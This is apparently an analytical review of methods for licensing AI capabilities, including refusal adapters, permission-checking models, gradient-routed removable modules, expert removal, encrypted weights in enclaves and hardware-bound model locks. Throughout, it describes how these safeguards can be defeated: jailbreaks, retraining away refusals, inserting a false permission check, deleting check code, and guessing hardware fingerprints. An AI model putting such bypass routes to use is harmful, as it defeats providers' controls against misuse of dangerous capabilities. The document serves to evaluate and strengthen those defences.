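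These leaks are larger than they look. The model normally scores 0.35 in law, so if it was as accurate as usual on the questions it answered, a score of 0.10 with seven locks means it answered more than a quarter of the law questions. These were ordinary questions, with no attempt to get round the lock. Using all eight locks brought every score back to zero, but a provider would rarely need that setting, because it applies only to customers who have bought nothing.

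### How far to trust the results

The attack figures depend on a crude test. He and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal words such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "unable". A nonsense reply therefore counts as a success for the attacker, while a reply that apologises and then solves the problem counts as a refusal. Marking the replies against the known answers to the maths problems would have shown how much of the capability the attacks recovered. The zero scores for ordinary requests are stronger evidence because they come from marking answers.

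Another weakness of those zero scores is that the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT‑4o in the ordinary way to refuse medical questions from unlicensed users. It refused every test question from the collection used in training, but only 1% of questions from a medical exam it had not trained on. With their rephrasing method, it refused 100% of both, but a smaller model refused only 64% of the exam questions. A model with Locket's mathematics lock might similarly refuse a competition problem and still do an engineer's calculations.

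The lock may reach further than that. It lowered general-knowledge scores by two or three points, but the test includes some maths questions, which a mathematics lock ought to refuse. Some of the reported damage to unlocked features may therefore be the lock working as intended. The overlap also shows how hard it is to separate features. He et al. acknowledge this interference and leave it unsolved. The problem would be more serious for dual-use subjects, since a question about how a vaccine works may belong to both medicine and virology, and a customer with only a medical licence would need an answer.

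He and colleagues attacked only models with a single lock. They argued that a prompt that beats one lock also beats it in combination with others, so testing single locks would show the worst case. But the merging rule can weaken each adapter, so a prompt that fails against the mathematics lock alone might succeed once the server has scaled that lock down to merge it with others. Since some ordinary requests got through six merged locks, determined attackers would probably do better than 5%.

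The factor τ also needs tuning. He and colleagues chose it separately for each combination of features, with values from 0.45 to 0.9, using 100 examples from each test set. Tuning on test examples makes the results look slightly better than they would be on new questions. Tuning each combination separately also undercuts the claim that Locket scales easily to more features, because ten features have 1,023 possible combinations. One value might work tolerably for all of them, but this has not been shown.

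All of the protection depends on users having only black-box access. Someone who had the weights of the underlying model could run it without the adapters, which would take less effort than breaking a password lock. Greenblatt and colleagues found that retraining quickly breaks even a password lock. For tasks that involve writing a long answer, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice tasks required a few hundred.

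### Why filters do not need a model for every combination

He and colleagues reject filters as an alternative, arguing that a provider would have to train classifiers for many combinations of features, and that the number would grow exponentially. This would be a serious objection if it were true, because the leading companies use filters.

The argument is mistaken because identifying the features a request needs is separate from checking the user's licence. A classifier does the first, and its answer doesn't depend on who sent the request. The second is a simple lookup, and the server answers if the licence covers every feature the request needs. For ten features, the provider needs ten classifiers, or one classifier with ten outputs. Locket avoids the combinatorial explosion in the same way, by training one adapter per feature and combining them later. Classifiers are easier to combine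 than adapters, since their outputs don't interfere with each other and need no merging rule.

An experiment in *Chain-of-Authorization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) supports this. As a baseline for their own method, the researchers trained one small classifier to predict which permission a question required. It covered biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in one test and 57 academic subjects in another, without a separate model for each combination of subjects. The classifier's mistakes lowered the accuracy of answers to licensed users by about 0.5 to 2.5 points with three subjects and by 13 to 14 points with 57. Finer categories therefore do cause problems for filters, because the filters make more mistakes, but they don't require more models.

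A stronger advantage of a trained lock over a filter is that the large model itself recognises the request. A request in cipher may get past a small classifier, but the large model must decode it before answering and may refuse at that point. Locket has not been tested on ciphers. A provider could use both a filter and a trained lock, and might then host a single permissive model with refusal adapters for unlicensed users.

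### Models that check permissions before answering

Locket's model receives no information about the user, because the server chooses the adapters. Other researchers give the model the user's permissions and train it to apply them. *SudoLM* has only two levels of access, but a real scheme also has to deal with users who hold a licence for something else. Li and colleagues tested this case with questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Their version of *SudoLM* replaced the secret key with permission labels in the system prompt. It answered between 4% and 18% of questions from users with no permission, depending on the model, but between 79% and 100% of questions from users with the wrong permission. The models had apparently learned to check whether a user had a permission, but not which one, so in a licensing scheme a cybersecurity tester could have got answers about pathogens.

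Li and colleagues' own method makes the model write out, before it answers, which permission the question requires, which permissions the user holds, and whether they match. The training examples include users with the right permission, the wrong one and none. With this check, the three models answered at most 0.14% of questions from users with the wrong permission, and at most 0.27% when the researchers added jailbreaks. The smallest model was less reliable at refusing users with no permission, and answered up to 9% of their questions when jailbreaks were used. For licensed users, accuracy fell little on the dangerous subjects, but by up to 10 points on the broader test of 57 subjects.

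The written check controls the answer. When Li and colleagues inserted a false mismatch into it, a model that had been answering permitted questions refused all of them. An attacker who inserted a false match might likewise get an answer they had no right to. A provider would have to stop users from writing any part of the check, including through services that let customers supply the opening words of the model's reply.

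Two related methods leave the weights unchanged and adjust the model's activations as it runs. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) computes the average activations for each permission from a small set of examples. For each request, the system measures how far the activations are from the average for the user's permission. The model answers normally if they are close and refuses if they are very far away. In between, the system pushes the activations towards the user's average and away from the averages for permissions the user lacks.

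They tested this on questions about a company with five departments. Attackers who pretended to have another role succeeded 8% to 10% of the time, compared with about 30% when rules in the system prompt were the only protection. The method needs no training but makes replies 10% to 25% slower. In *PERMIT*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead train a small set of adjustments for each permission. They report that 0% to 2.5% of answers leaked restricted information from a hospital's records.

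These results transfer only partly to capability licences. A company that wants to keep salary records from its sales staff is protecting particular facts, and it could also leave the records out of the prompt. With an ability such as exploit writing, there is no document to withhold. Much of the research on permissions concerns office cases like the salary example. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) trains one model to recognise the roles in an organisation, and *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) criticises that work for using small, simplified datasets.

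### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) also uses a secret key, but applies it to the model's weights instead of the prompt. The key is a list of swaps that moves about 5% of the weights to different positions. The weights work as an ordinary public model until the swaps turn them into a second model with extra abilities. The developer has to train both arrangements together from the start, because rearranging a finished model would destroy it. This adds as little as 5% to the cost of training.

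In tests by El Feghali and colleagues, a model with 650 million weights learned Spanish only in its keyed arrangement. A smaller model memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Applying a random 90% of the correct swaps recovered almost nothing. The researchers also gave an attacker the weights and half of the biographies. Fine-tuning the public arrangement on that half revealed none of the others. They contrast this result with the ease of breaking password locks.

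The comparison favors the new method because invented biographies are unrelated, so learning 200 of them doesn't help with the rest. Learning one skill can help with others, as Greenblatt and colleagues found when retraining on one subject unlocked others. An attacker who fine-tuned the public arrangement on a few exploits might recover much of the ability to write more, and the biography test can't rule that out. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that their models are tiny by current standards and that they have not proved the method secure.

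The key can also be shared, like a password. For a model with 100 billion weights it would take up only about 266 kilobytes, so a holder could pass it on as easily as the issuer sent it. If the developer had published the weights, it could not revoke the key, because anyone with a copy of both could keep using them.

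## Capabilities stored in removable modules

A model that refuses to explain how to alter a virus may still contain all the knowledge it needs to answer. Locket's refusal adapters leave that knowledge in place, as most trained locks do. If the model never learned the material, a jailbreak can stop it from refusing, but the answer will be vague or wrong.

A model that answers badly on a subject may lack the capability, or the capability may be present but suppressed. Researchers tell the two cases apart by retraining the model on a small amount of material from that subject. A suppressed capability returns almost at once, while a model that lacks it has to learn the subject more or less from the beginning.

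### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to produce a model without a particular capability is data filtering, which removes the relevant text from the training data. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading developers increasingly do this, but that they find the text with classifiers that need little compute. One published classifier for hazardous biology caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous. Using it meant discarding more than 8% of the training data.

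The bigger obstacle for licensing is the cost of training a separate model for every profile. Four restricted domains, each included or left out, give 16 profiles, so the developer would have to train, test and host 16 models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* (2026) describes even two separately filtered versions of a frontier model as prohibitively expensive. Two versions would also restrict access crudely, since a virologist who needed the unfiltered one would get the cybersecurity material as well.

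A developer can reduce training by building one filtered model and fine-tuning a copy for each restricted domain. In tests by Roland and colleagues, this approach worked about as well as filtering, but the provider still has to host a complete model for every profile.

### Why unlearning is weaker

Unlearning starts from a fully trained model, so the developer needs only one expensive training run. But by then the restricted knowledge shares weights with ordinary knowledge. An unlearning method has to adjust those weights without damaging the rest of the model, and the easiest adjustment is often one that stops the restricted knowledge from reaching the output.

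Shilov and colleagues measured how much retraining it took to restore biology knowledge removed from small models trained on English Wikipedia. They retrained each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all the articles. A model treated with RMU, a standard unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal activations on the unwanted subject, needed 13 million tokens. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science needed 92 million.

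Unlearned knowledge can return even when nobody is trying to recover it. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied the unlearning method RMU to Qwen3.5, an open model with 35 billion weights. The model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, fell from 83.2% to 44.1%, where guessing would score 25%. After they fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions, leaving out the life-science material, its accuracy rose to 78.3%.

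### How GRAM works

Roland and colleagues designed GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) to get the effect of many filtered models from one training run. After each batch of text, training calculates a set of adjustments to the model's weights, called a gradient. Gradient routing controls which weights receive those adjustments, so that text on a given subject changes only a chosen part of the model.

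A standard language model has a block of artificial neurons in every layer that does much of the processing. GRAM keeps this block as the core and puts a small extra module beside it for each restricted domain. With four domains, the layer computes

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + m₃E₃(h) + m₄E₄(h) + m₅E₅(h)

where h is the input to the layer, E₁ is the core and E₂ to E₅ are the modules. Each m is a switch, 1 for on and 0 for off. The core has no switch because it always runs.

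Training needs a label for each batch of text, and the label determines what happens:

1. If the text is general, the core processes it and learns from it. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns.
2. If the text comes from a restricted domain such as virology, the core and the virology module process it together. The virology module always learns from it, and the core does so only some of the time.
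3. Every other module stays off and doesn't change.

The first step includes a random module so that the core works properly regardless of which modules are active. In an experiment without this step, the core's score on general text fell from 0.98 to 0.87 when a module was active.

Anthropic explains GRAM in its simplest form, in which the general weights stay frozen while the model learns from virology text. In the largest experiments, however, about half of the restricted batches also updated the general weights. This helps the model make better use of a small amount of specialist text, but it also puts some of the restricted knowledge in weights the provider can't remove. A developer who cares mainly about misuse would want fewer restricted batches to update the general weights, and would have to accept weaker performance for licensed users.

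The provider's server looks up each licence holder's profile and switches on the matching modules. With four modules, one training run can supply 2⁴ = 16 profiles. The server can also run a module at partial strength. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a module's weight from 0 to 1, performance in the module's domain rose with the weight, while performance on general text stayed level.

In Wybitul's proposed separate-module design, the model itself would switch on its modules. In GRAM, the server selects them, so a user can't persuade the model to activate one. GRAM also fails more safely than Locket, because a fault that stops the server from attaching modules leaves users with only the core. But a thief who copied the complete model from the provider would also have all the modules.

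### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measured loss, which is low when a model predicts the next token well. They did not test whether their models could carry out restricted tasks. Because losses are hard to compare between subjects, the researchers converted each one into a compute ratio, which shows how far through its training an ordinary model was when it reached the same loss.

Suppose the ordinary model trains on everything for 100,000 steps. If a GRAM model with its virology module off predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did at step 60,000, its compute ratio for virology is 0.6. In symbols,

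compute ratio = L⁻¹(loss of the tested model) / L⁻¹(final loss of the ordinary model)

where L(s) is the ordinary model's loss on that subject after s steps, and L⁻¹ turns a loss back into a number of steps. An ideal lock would score 1 on everything the licence covers and 0 on everything else.

No method gets close to 0, because a model trained without virology papers still learns English and some general science. A model trained on filtered data is therefore a more useful baseline than 0.

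A ratio of 0.6 is also a smaller drop in ability than it sounds, because models improve quickly early in training and slowly later. If loss fell in proportion to s^(−0.1), an invented but plausible curve, a ratio of 0.6 would mean a loss only about 5% higher than the ordinary model's. A model that is dangerous in some subject when finished might also be dangerous 60% of the way through its training.

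### Children's stories

The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories, sorted into 48 topics. Roland and colleagues treated four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, as restricted and trained a model with 26 million weights. They compared GRAM with filtering, adapters, and an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text.

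| Method | General text | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Capability-adding adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The first two columns should be high and the last two low. GRAM came within 0.02 of filtering on every measure, using one run instead of five. Retraining almost completely undid MaxEnt's removal. The adapters appear to remove topics best, but the adapter model was also worse at general text, so general weakness probably explains part of its low score.

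One story prompt begins with a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, the GRAM model wrote that he found a small glowing alien in the yard. The story was still coherent with the module off, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

Roland and colleagues also raised the number of restricted topics from 4 to 20. Performance on permitted topics stayed about level, and removal became slightly weaker. They expected the weaker removal because the same amount of restricted text was now spread across more topics.

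### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment used real text and a model with 800 million weights. The general training data was about 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. The restricted data was 40 million tokens in each of four domains: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general data included papers in the same format as the restricted ones, so a model couldn't do better on virology just by learning how papers are laid out.

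GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, using a fifth of the training compute. With the virology module on, the model's compute ratio for virology was about 0.98. Roland and colleagues looked at individual words and found that switching a module off mainly damaged performance on specialist terms such as "viral" and "fission" and hardly affected ordinary vocabulary.

They then simulated an attacker who had the model without its modules and retrained it on one restricted domain. The retraining mostly undid MaxEnt's removal, while GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did. Data limited the attack more than computing effort did. The attacker could go over the material up to 200 times, and the test counted the best result, but the material was only half a million tokens, or 1.3% of what each module had learned from. Much of the original material came from public archives, and a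 real attacker with the weights could collect far more of it.

The result is good evidence that GRAM removes a capability about as thoroughly as filtering, but weaker evidence that either method would stop a well-supplied attacker. GRAM protects much better against an unlicensed user who can only send prompts, because that user can't retrain the model.

### When half the labels are missing

Both experiments assumed that every piece of text had a correct label, but no developer has labels that complete. Roland and colleagues therefore hid half the labels and trained models with 400 million weights. Filtering had to treat the unlabelled text as general, so the filtered model was trained on half of the restricted material. GRAM ran and trained every module on the unlabelled text.

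With all the modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the restricted domains was 0.60. Filtering and adapters both scored 0.85, meaning they removed the restricted capabilities much less effectively. On general text, GRAM did slightly worse than filtering, scoring 0.96 against 0.99.

The likely explanation is absorption. Once labelled virology papers have made one module good at virology, the model relies mostly on that module for the subject, so an unlabelled virology paper mostly changes the same module. Roland and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis that still needs direct study.

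They also hid the labels at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless document. Roland and colleagues list such non-random errors as an open question. The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues is somewhat reassuring. It used an earlier form of gradient routing with labels from a real classifier and removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same performance on other subjects. Training took about 6% more compute.

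### Adapters that add a capability

Each of Locket's adapters removes a feature, but an adapter can also add one. The developer trains a model on data filtered to remove the restricted domains, freezes it, and trains a separate adapter on each of those domains. Licensed users get the model with the relevant adapter, and everyone else gets the model without it.

In the 800-million-weight test, these adapters did nearly as well as GRAM when used one at a time. They are also simpler, because developers already have the software to train and serve them. A developer can add one later for a new domain, as long as the original filtering removed that domain. Roland and colleagues warn that their setting suited adapters, since each had to learn only a small amount of text. Adapters may lack the capacity to learn a large field.

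The difference appeared when a user had several licences. With all four GRAM modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, but turning on all four adapters lowered performance in every domain. Roland and colleagues don't know why GRAM's modules combine better. The shape of the added parts doesn't seem to matter, because when they trained adapters by GRAM's method and GRAM-style modules by the adapter method, each gave results typical of its training method.

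Their published comparisons cover the core alone, each module alone and all four together, which is six of the 16 profiles. A provider would have to test the other ten. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, tested a different design, which weakens selected parts of a single model for each user. Combined restrictions mostly kept restricted subjects suppressed, but they sometimes damaged other abilities, even where each restriction had been harmless alone. On new test questions, the suppression was at most half as strong as on the questions used to choose the settings, and for cybersecurity it disappeared.

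### What happens in larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the real-text experiment at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data along with model size. They reported results for the profile that keeps virology and removes the other three domains. GRAM and the adapters stayed close to filtering at every size. As the models grew, they fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed domains, and retraining recovered less of the difference.

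The first trend probably reflects a difference in what small and large models learn from the same text. Much of what a small model learns from nuclear physics papers, for example, is ordinary scientific English, which it can also learn from other sources. A large model already knows scientific English, so more of its improvement comes from the nuclear physics itself.

The retraining trend is partly a result of the test design. The attacker had half a million tokens for retraining at every model size. For the smallest model, this was more than a fifth of the text on each restricted domain in the full training data, and for the largest it was about 0.2%. A real attacker facing a larger model could use more data. Roland and colleagues also point out that the gap is relative. A larger model with a subject removed is still better at that subject in absolute terms than a smaller one with the same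 removal.

Roland and colleagues did only one training run at each of the two largest sizes. The 5-billion-weight GRAM model also did unexpectedly well on virology with its module on, which they trace to a change in training settings. Even that model is far smaller than the models companies sell, so the experiments provide little direct evidence about frontier models.

### Moving a capability out of a finished model

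GRAM left open whether the separation survives post-training (the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and whether a lower loss score means worse answers. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues addressed both questions with REX, a method for models that have completed their main training.

REX works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. The method has four steps:

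1. In each layer, find the eight experts that hazardous text uses most heavily compared with general text, and add copies of them as new experts.
2. Continue training, so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones. The router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.
3. Take the new experts out and apply a light round of unlearning to what remains.
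4. Put them back for post-training, then take them out again to make the public version. Authorised users get the version that still has them.

These are the results for Qwen3.5 on the hazardous biology test:

| Version | Accuracy before post-training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| REX, with the new experts | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| REX, experts absent during post-training | 32.4% | 63.0% |
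| REX, experts present during post-training and then removed | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Unlearning with RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% |

Authorised users lose little performance, and the public version still scores well below the unlearned model. These results are the best evidence so far that removable modules can survive post-training in a model of useful size, and they are based on answers to questions rather than loss. However, answering multiple-choice questions is still very different from helping someone in a laboratory.

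Before the unlearning step, the model still scored 62.9% with the experts removed, so much of the hazardous knowledge had stayed in the original weights. The low final score also depends on the developer doing the post-training with the experts attached, so that they absorb any biology knowledge that comes back. A customer who fine-tuned the public version would get a result closer to the third row, where accuracy nearly doubled. That was ordinary fine-tuning with no life-science material, and a deliberate attack would probably recover more. The public version of another model, Intern-S2, finished at 55.0% even when the post-training was done with the experts attached.

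### Showing that a module stayed off

A provider may also need to show an auditor that a restricted module did not run for an unlicensed user. In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) added private experts to two open models and activated them only if a trusted record showed that the user had permission. The prompt could not change the record, and access was denied if the record was missing or malformed. No private expert ran in 96 attempts that should have failed, including attempts by users posing as administrators. In a separate check on 200 benchmark tasks, they counted 1,225 calls to an ordinary adapter that was supposed to be off, about 0.04% of the number when it was on.

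Huang and Singh's expert modules improved the use of software tools, which is more like a premium feature than a dangerous capability. Success rose from 50.7% to 72.0% on one test but hardly changed on another. Huang and Singh state that their result concerns which parts of the model run. The public model may still have the same skill in its original weights, so using this kind of control for a dangerous capability would also require filtering or something like GRAM.

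### Entangled capabilities

These methods all assume that a developer can separate a restricted capability from the abilities everyone should have. Vaccine design and pathogen design, however, draw on much of the same biology. If that shared biology stays in the core model, the model keeps some of the dangerous ability, and if it goes into the removable module, unlicensed users lose something they need.

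In the REX results, the version of Intern-S2 that had only been through unlearning scored 85.8% on ten biology and health subjects in a general-knowledge test, while the version without the new experts scored 68.2%. On all other subjects, the two versions scored within a point of each other. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning had hidden answers while REX removed knowledge. They are probably right, but a medical student without a licence would get noticeably worse tutoring from the model.

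Cybersecurity may be harder still, because writing an exploit takes general skill in programming and in reasoning about how software fails, which a good coding assistant also needs. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from academic papers, so removing it takes away terminology and known techniques but may leave much of that skill. The GRAM experiments don't show how much of the skill remains, because they measured only how well the model predicted the papers.

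A model can also use information it did not learn in training. If an unlicensed user pastes a virology paper into the prompt, or the model finds one with a search tool, withholding the module restricts the model less, especially when the task needs only a few facts rather than extensive background knowledge. A provider would therefore still want a filter, at least for the most dangerous subjects.

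### Use in products

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and says it is not sure it ever will. In July 2026, Anthropic mentioned modular training as a possible way to make models with published weights safer, but announced no plans to use it. Roland and colleagues accept that the method would add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

Timing may also be an obstacle, because GRAM's modules must be in place when training begins. A company would have to choose its licence categories before it knew which of the finished model's capabilities would be dangerous. If testing revealed an unexpected dangerous capability, the company would have to restart training or use a filter instead. REX avoids this problem by working on a finished model, but it removes less of the capability.

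## Locks for models that leave the provider's servers

Some customers can't send their data to an AI company. A hospital may have to keep patient records on its own machines, and a government may insist that a model run inside its borders. These customers want a copy of the model, but anyone with a usable copy has access to the weights and can bypass server-side filters and Locket's refusal adapters.

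Suppose the provider ships the model with a program that checks a signed permission before each answer. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, write this simple design as

output = M(x) if p is a valid permission for x, and a refusal otherwise

where M is the model, x is the prompt and p is the permission. The signature may be impossible to forge, but the customer doesn't need to forge it. They can find the line of code that performs the check, delete it and keep M. If the refusals are in the weights, the customer can retrain the model until it stops refusing. The provider can't undo either change, because it has no control over the machine that holds the copy.

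### Encrypted weights and attestation

A provider can encrypt the weights before sending them, but a model can't normally run on encrypted weights. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that inference, the computation that produces an answer, needs direct access to the weights' values. The customer's machine therefore has to decrypt the weights somewhere the customer can't see them.

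Confidential computing provides such a place, called a trusted execution environment or enclave. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory with keys that the operating system and its administrators never have. It also detects tampering and can produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software started inside the enclave. Intel and AMD build enclaves into server processors, and Nvidia's recent AI chips extend the protection to the graphics processor (GPU), where most of a large model's computation runs.

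Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how a provider releases a key to an enclave. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes a similar exchange designed by OPAQUE, a confidential-computing company. Together they give these steps:

1. The provider encrypts the weights, sends them to the customer and keeps the decryption key in a key service.
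2. The customer's machine starts an enclave with software that the provider has approved. The hardware measures this software by calculating a hash of it.
3. The software asks for the decryption key, and the key service replies with a random challenge that it will accept only once.
4. The processor and the GPU sign reports about themselves. This evidence ties together the challenge, the measurement and a temporary public key for the enclave.
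5. The key service, or a verifier working for it, checks that the signatures trace back to the chip manufacturers, that the certificates are still valid and that the measurement matches the approved software.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can read it.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and runs the model.

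The challenge stops a customer from recording the reports of an honest machine and replaying them from a dishonest one.

The provider can check a licence at two points. The key service can refuse to release the key to an unlicensed customer, which withholds the whole model. To withhold one capability, the provider has to put the check in the approved software, along with a filter or refusal adapters. The customer can't delete that check, because altered software produces a different measurement and doesn't receive the key. Cheng and colleagues outline a version in which the enclave verifies a permission for each request.

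In principle, any lock that works on the provider's server could also work on a customer's machine. A provider could encrypt each GRAM module with a separate key and release only the keys that the customer's licence covers. Current commercial designs are simpler and protect the model as a whole.

### Products and their performance

Nvidia publishes a reference design for companies that want to install proprietary models on customers' premises. The security company Fortanix sells a version of this setup with Nvidia. Fortanix quotes an engineer at ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice models, as saying that the setup lets government, healthcare and finance customers run ElevenLabs's models on their own servers. McKay reports in *NVIDIA and Google Partner to Bring Gemini AI Models On-Prem* that Google is working with Nvidia to offer Gemini on customers' premises.

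In September 2026, OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for the conditions under which a customer's machine may decrypt a model. An OPAQUE executive told Pogorelec that it "protects the model from the customer". OPAQUE says it ran the protocol on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs as one ordinary program with made-up hardware reports. Its 91 tests check the protocol's logic but skip the GPU's cryptographic checks.

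Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reported that Nvidia launched Confidential Bare Metal on 21 October for AI developers who run sensitive work on other companies' servers. Nvidia treats the owner of the hardware as untrusted but still trusts the tenant's own software and administrators. The product can protect an AI lab from the company whose servers it rents, but it is less useful for licensing, because if the tenant were a licensed customer, the customer's own administrators would be trusted.

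Encryption used to be an obvious objection to running large models this way, because it slows down traffic between chips. Recent measurements suggest that the cost is now small for well-configured systems:

| Test | Chip | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*: one GPU, improved software | B200 | Under 1% |
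| Same study: four GPUs | B200 | About 1.5% |
| Same study: eight GPUs | B200 | About 3% |
| Same study: one GPU, standard software | B200 | About 35–39% |
| Same study: training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but their comparison is careful. They used the same machine and model files and changed only the confidential-computing settings. They traced much of the 35–39% loss to the way standard software sends a GPU many small instructions. Each one takes about 12 microseconds longer when the command channel is encrypted. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, a step took 2.4 times as long with the protection on, but only about 4% longer when the software bundled the instructions into one.

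Other tests broadly agree. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty on Nvidia's H200 shrank as inputs grew and the chip processed more requests together. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reported a fairly stable gap in throughput, although the larger of its two models reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when protected. Nvidia itself reports 98% of unprotected performance in *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to reject enclaves, but these figures don't measure how well an enclave resists attack.

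### What the provider gives up

In Nvidia's reference design, the model provider does not see the customer's inputs or outputs. Nvidia says the customer decides what goes into the model, where the answers go and what operational data anyone may keep. This privacy is the main reason to install the model locally, but it removes the monitoring that licensing schemes meant to prevent misuse rely on. A filter in the approved software can still block individual requests, but the provider can't look for patterns across requests unless the customer agrees to send reports.

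Revocation also becomes slower. OPAQUE's standard lets a builder withdraw access, but an enclave that already has the key can keep running until it restarts or its software stops it. The approved software would have to renew its permission at intervals, and a customer who blocked the connection could keep using the model until the next renewal was due. For a disconnected network, the provider would need a key service on the customer's site or a signed licence of the kind Petrie designed for chips.

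Attestation shows that the enclave is running the approved software, but that software may have flaws. Nvidia lists application vulnerabilities among the risks its design does not cover. If a bug let a user read the enclave's memory, the user could copy the weights even though every signature was genuine. Jailbreaks still work too, because the customer can prompt the protected model just as they could prompt one on the provider's server.

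The provider has to trust the chip manufacturers, whose keys authenticate every report, and whoever runs the verifier and the key service. The customer has to trust the same hardware with its data. Researchers have shown physical attacks on confidential-computing chips, and Pogorelec notes that no one can tell from a valid signature whether an attacker has extracted the key that made it. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced physical attackers as a problem hardware designers still have to solve.

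Physical attacks are a bigger problem for licensing than for ordinary cloud computing, because a dishonest licence holder owns the machine and can take it apart in private, while a cloud company has a reputation to lose and many customers watching it. One successful attack is enough, since the decrypted weights will then run on any suitable computer. Encrypted weights therefore suit a bank or hospital that the issuer has already vetted, but they are a poor substitute for vetting an unknown applicant.

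### Tying a model to particular hardware

Many devices have no enclave. For these, *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) proposes making a model hard or impossible to use on an unauthorised chip. The paper assumes an attacker who has the locked weights but not the authorised hardware.

Their soft locks exploit differences in how chips do arithmetic. Some chips can store weights in compact number formats, and some can save time by skipping weights that are zero. A provider fine-tunes the model to work in the form that the authorised chip uses and to fail in another form. The training minimises

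L_lock = L(authorised form) + λ(ε − L(unauthorised form))²

where L is the model's error. The first part rewards good answers in the authorised form. The second part pushes the error in the unauthorised form towards a chosen high value, ε, and λ sets how much this matters.

This worked well on small image classifiers. The authorised form of one model sorted pictures into ten categories with 93% accuracy. When Clifford and colleagues pruned it by setting a quarter of its weights to zero, accuracy fell to about 10%, no better than guessing. A lock between two 8-bit number formats failed. The authorised version of the larger model was 50% accurate, 39 percentage points lower than before, and the unauthorised version was just 7 points less accurate than the authorised one.

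An attacker can get around a soft lock in several ways. In some tests, retraining the model for about five passes through the training data restored most of its accuracy on unauthorised hardware, although in others retraining never fully restored it. Adding random noise to the weights, which takes much less computation, sometimes recovered a lot of performance. The attacker can also use software to imitate the authorised chip. In one test on a language model with 2.7 billion weights, this roughly halved the speed, from 4,692 tokens per second to 2,468. That slowdown might deter a business that serves millions of customers, but it would hardly matter to someone who wanted one working exploit.

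Hard locks scramble the weights with a key calculated from the hardware. The authorised device recalculates this key, which Clifford and colleagues call a fingerprint, and unscrambles the weights as it loads them. They propose three sources:

- Clock fingerprint: the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to add numbers repeatedly. GPUs from the same family can share it.
- Rounding fingerprint: the tiny errors left after a series of calculations. These differ between GPU models and software versions.
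- Memory fingerprint: the random state of a chip's memory when it powers on, which can identify a single chip.

A clock fingerprint has at most 20 bits of randomness, or about a million possibilities. On a 2025 poster about *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford and colleagues estimate how long it would take to try every fingerprint on a small image model. With ordinary encryption, each guess takes 0.3 seconds, and all of them take under four days. A quick statistical test can detect a wrong guess because it produces weights with an unnatural distribution. If the provider shuffles the weights instead, every guess produces the same distribution, so the attacker has to run the model to check each one. Each guess then takes 2.7 seconds, and all of them take about 33 days, though an attacker with 33 machines could finish in a day.

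An attacker may not even need to guess, because they could buy or rent one GPU of each likely type and measure its fingerprint. The memory fingerprint has more than 256 bits, too many to guess, but it needs firmware support that the GPUs lack.

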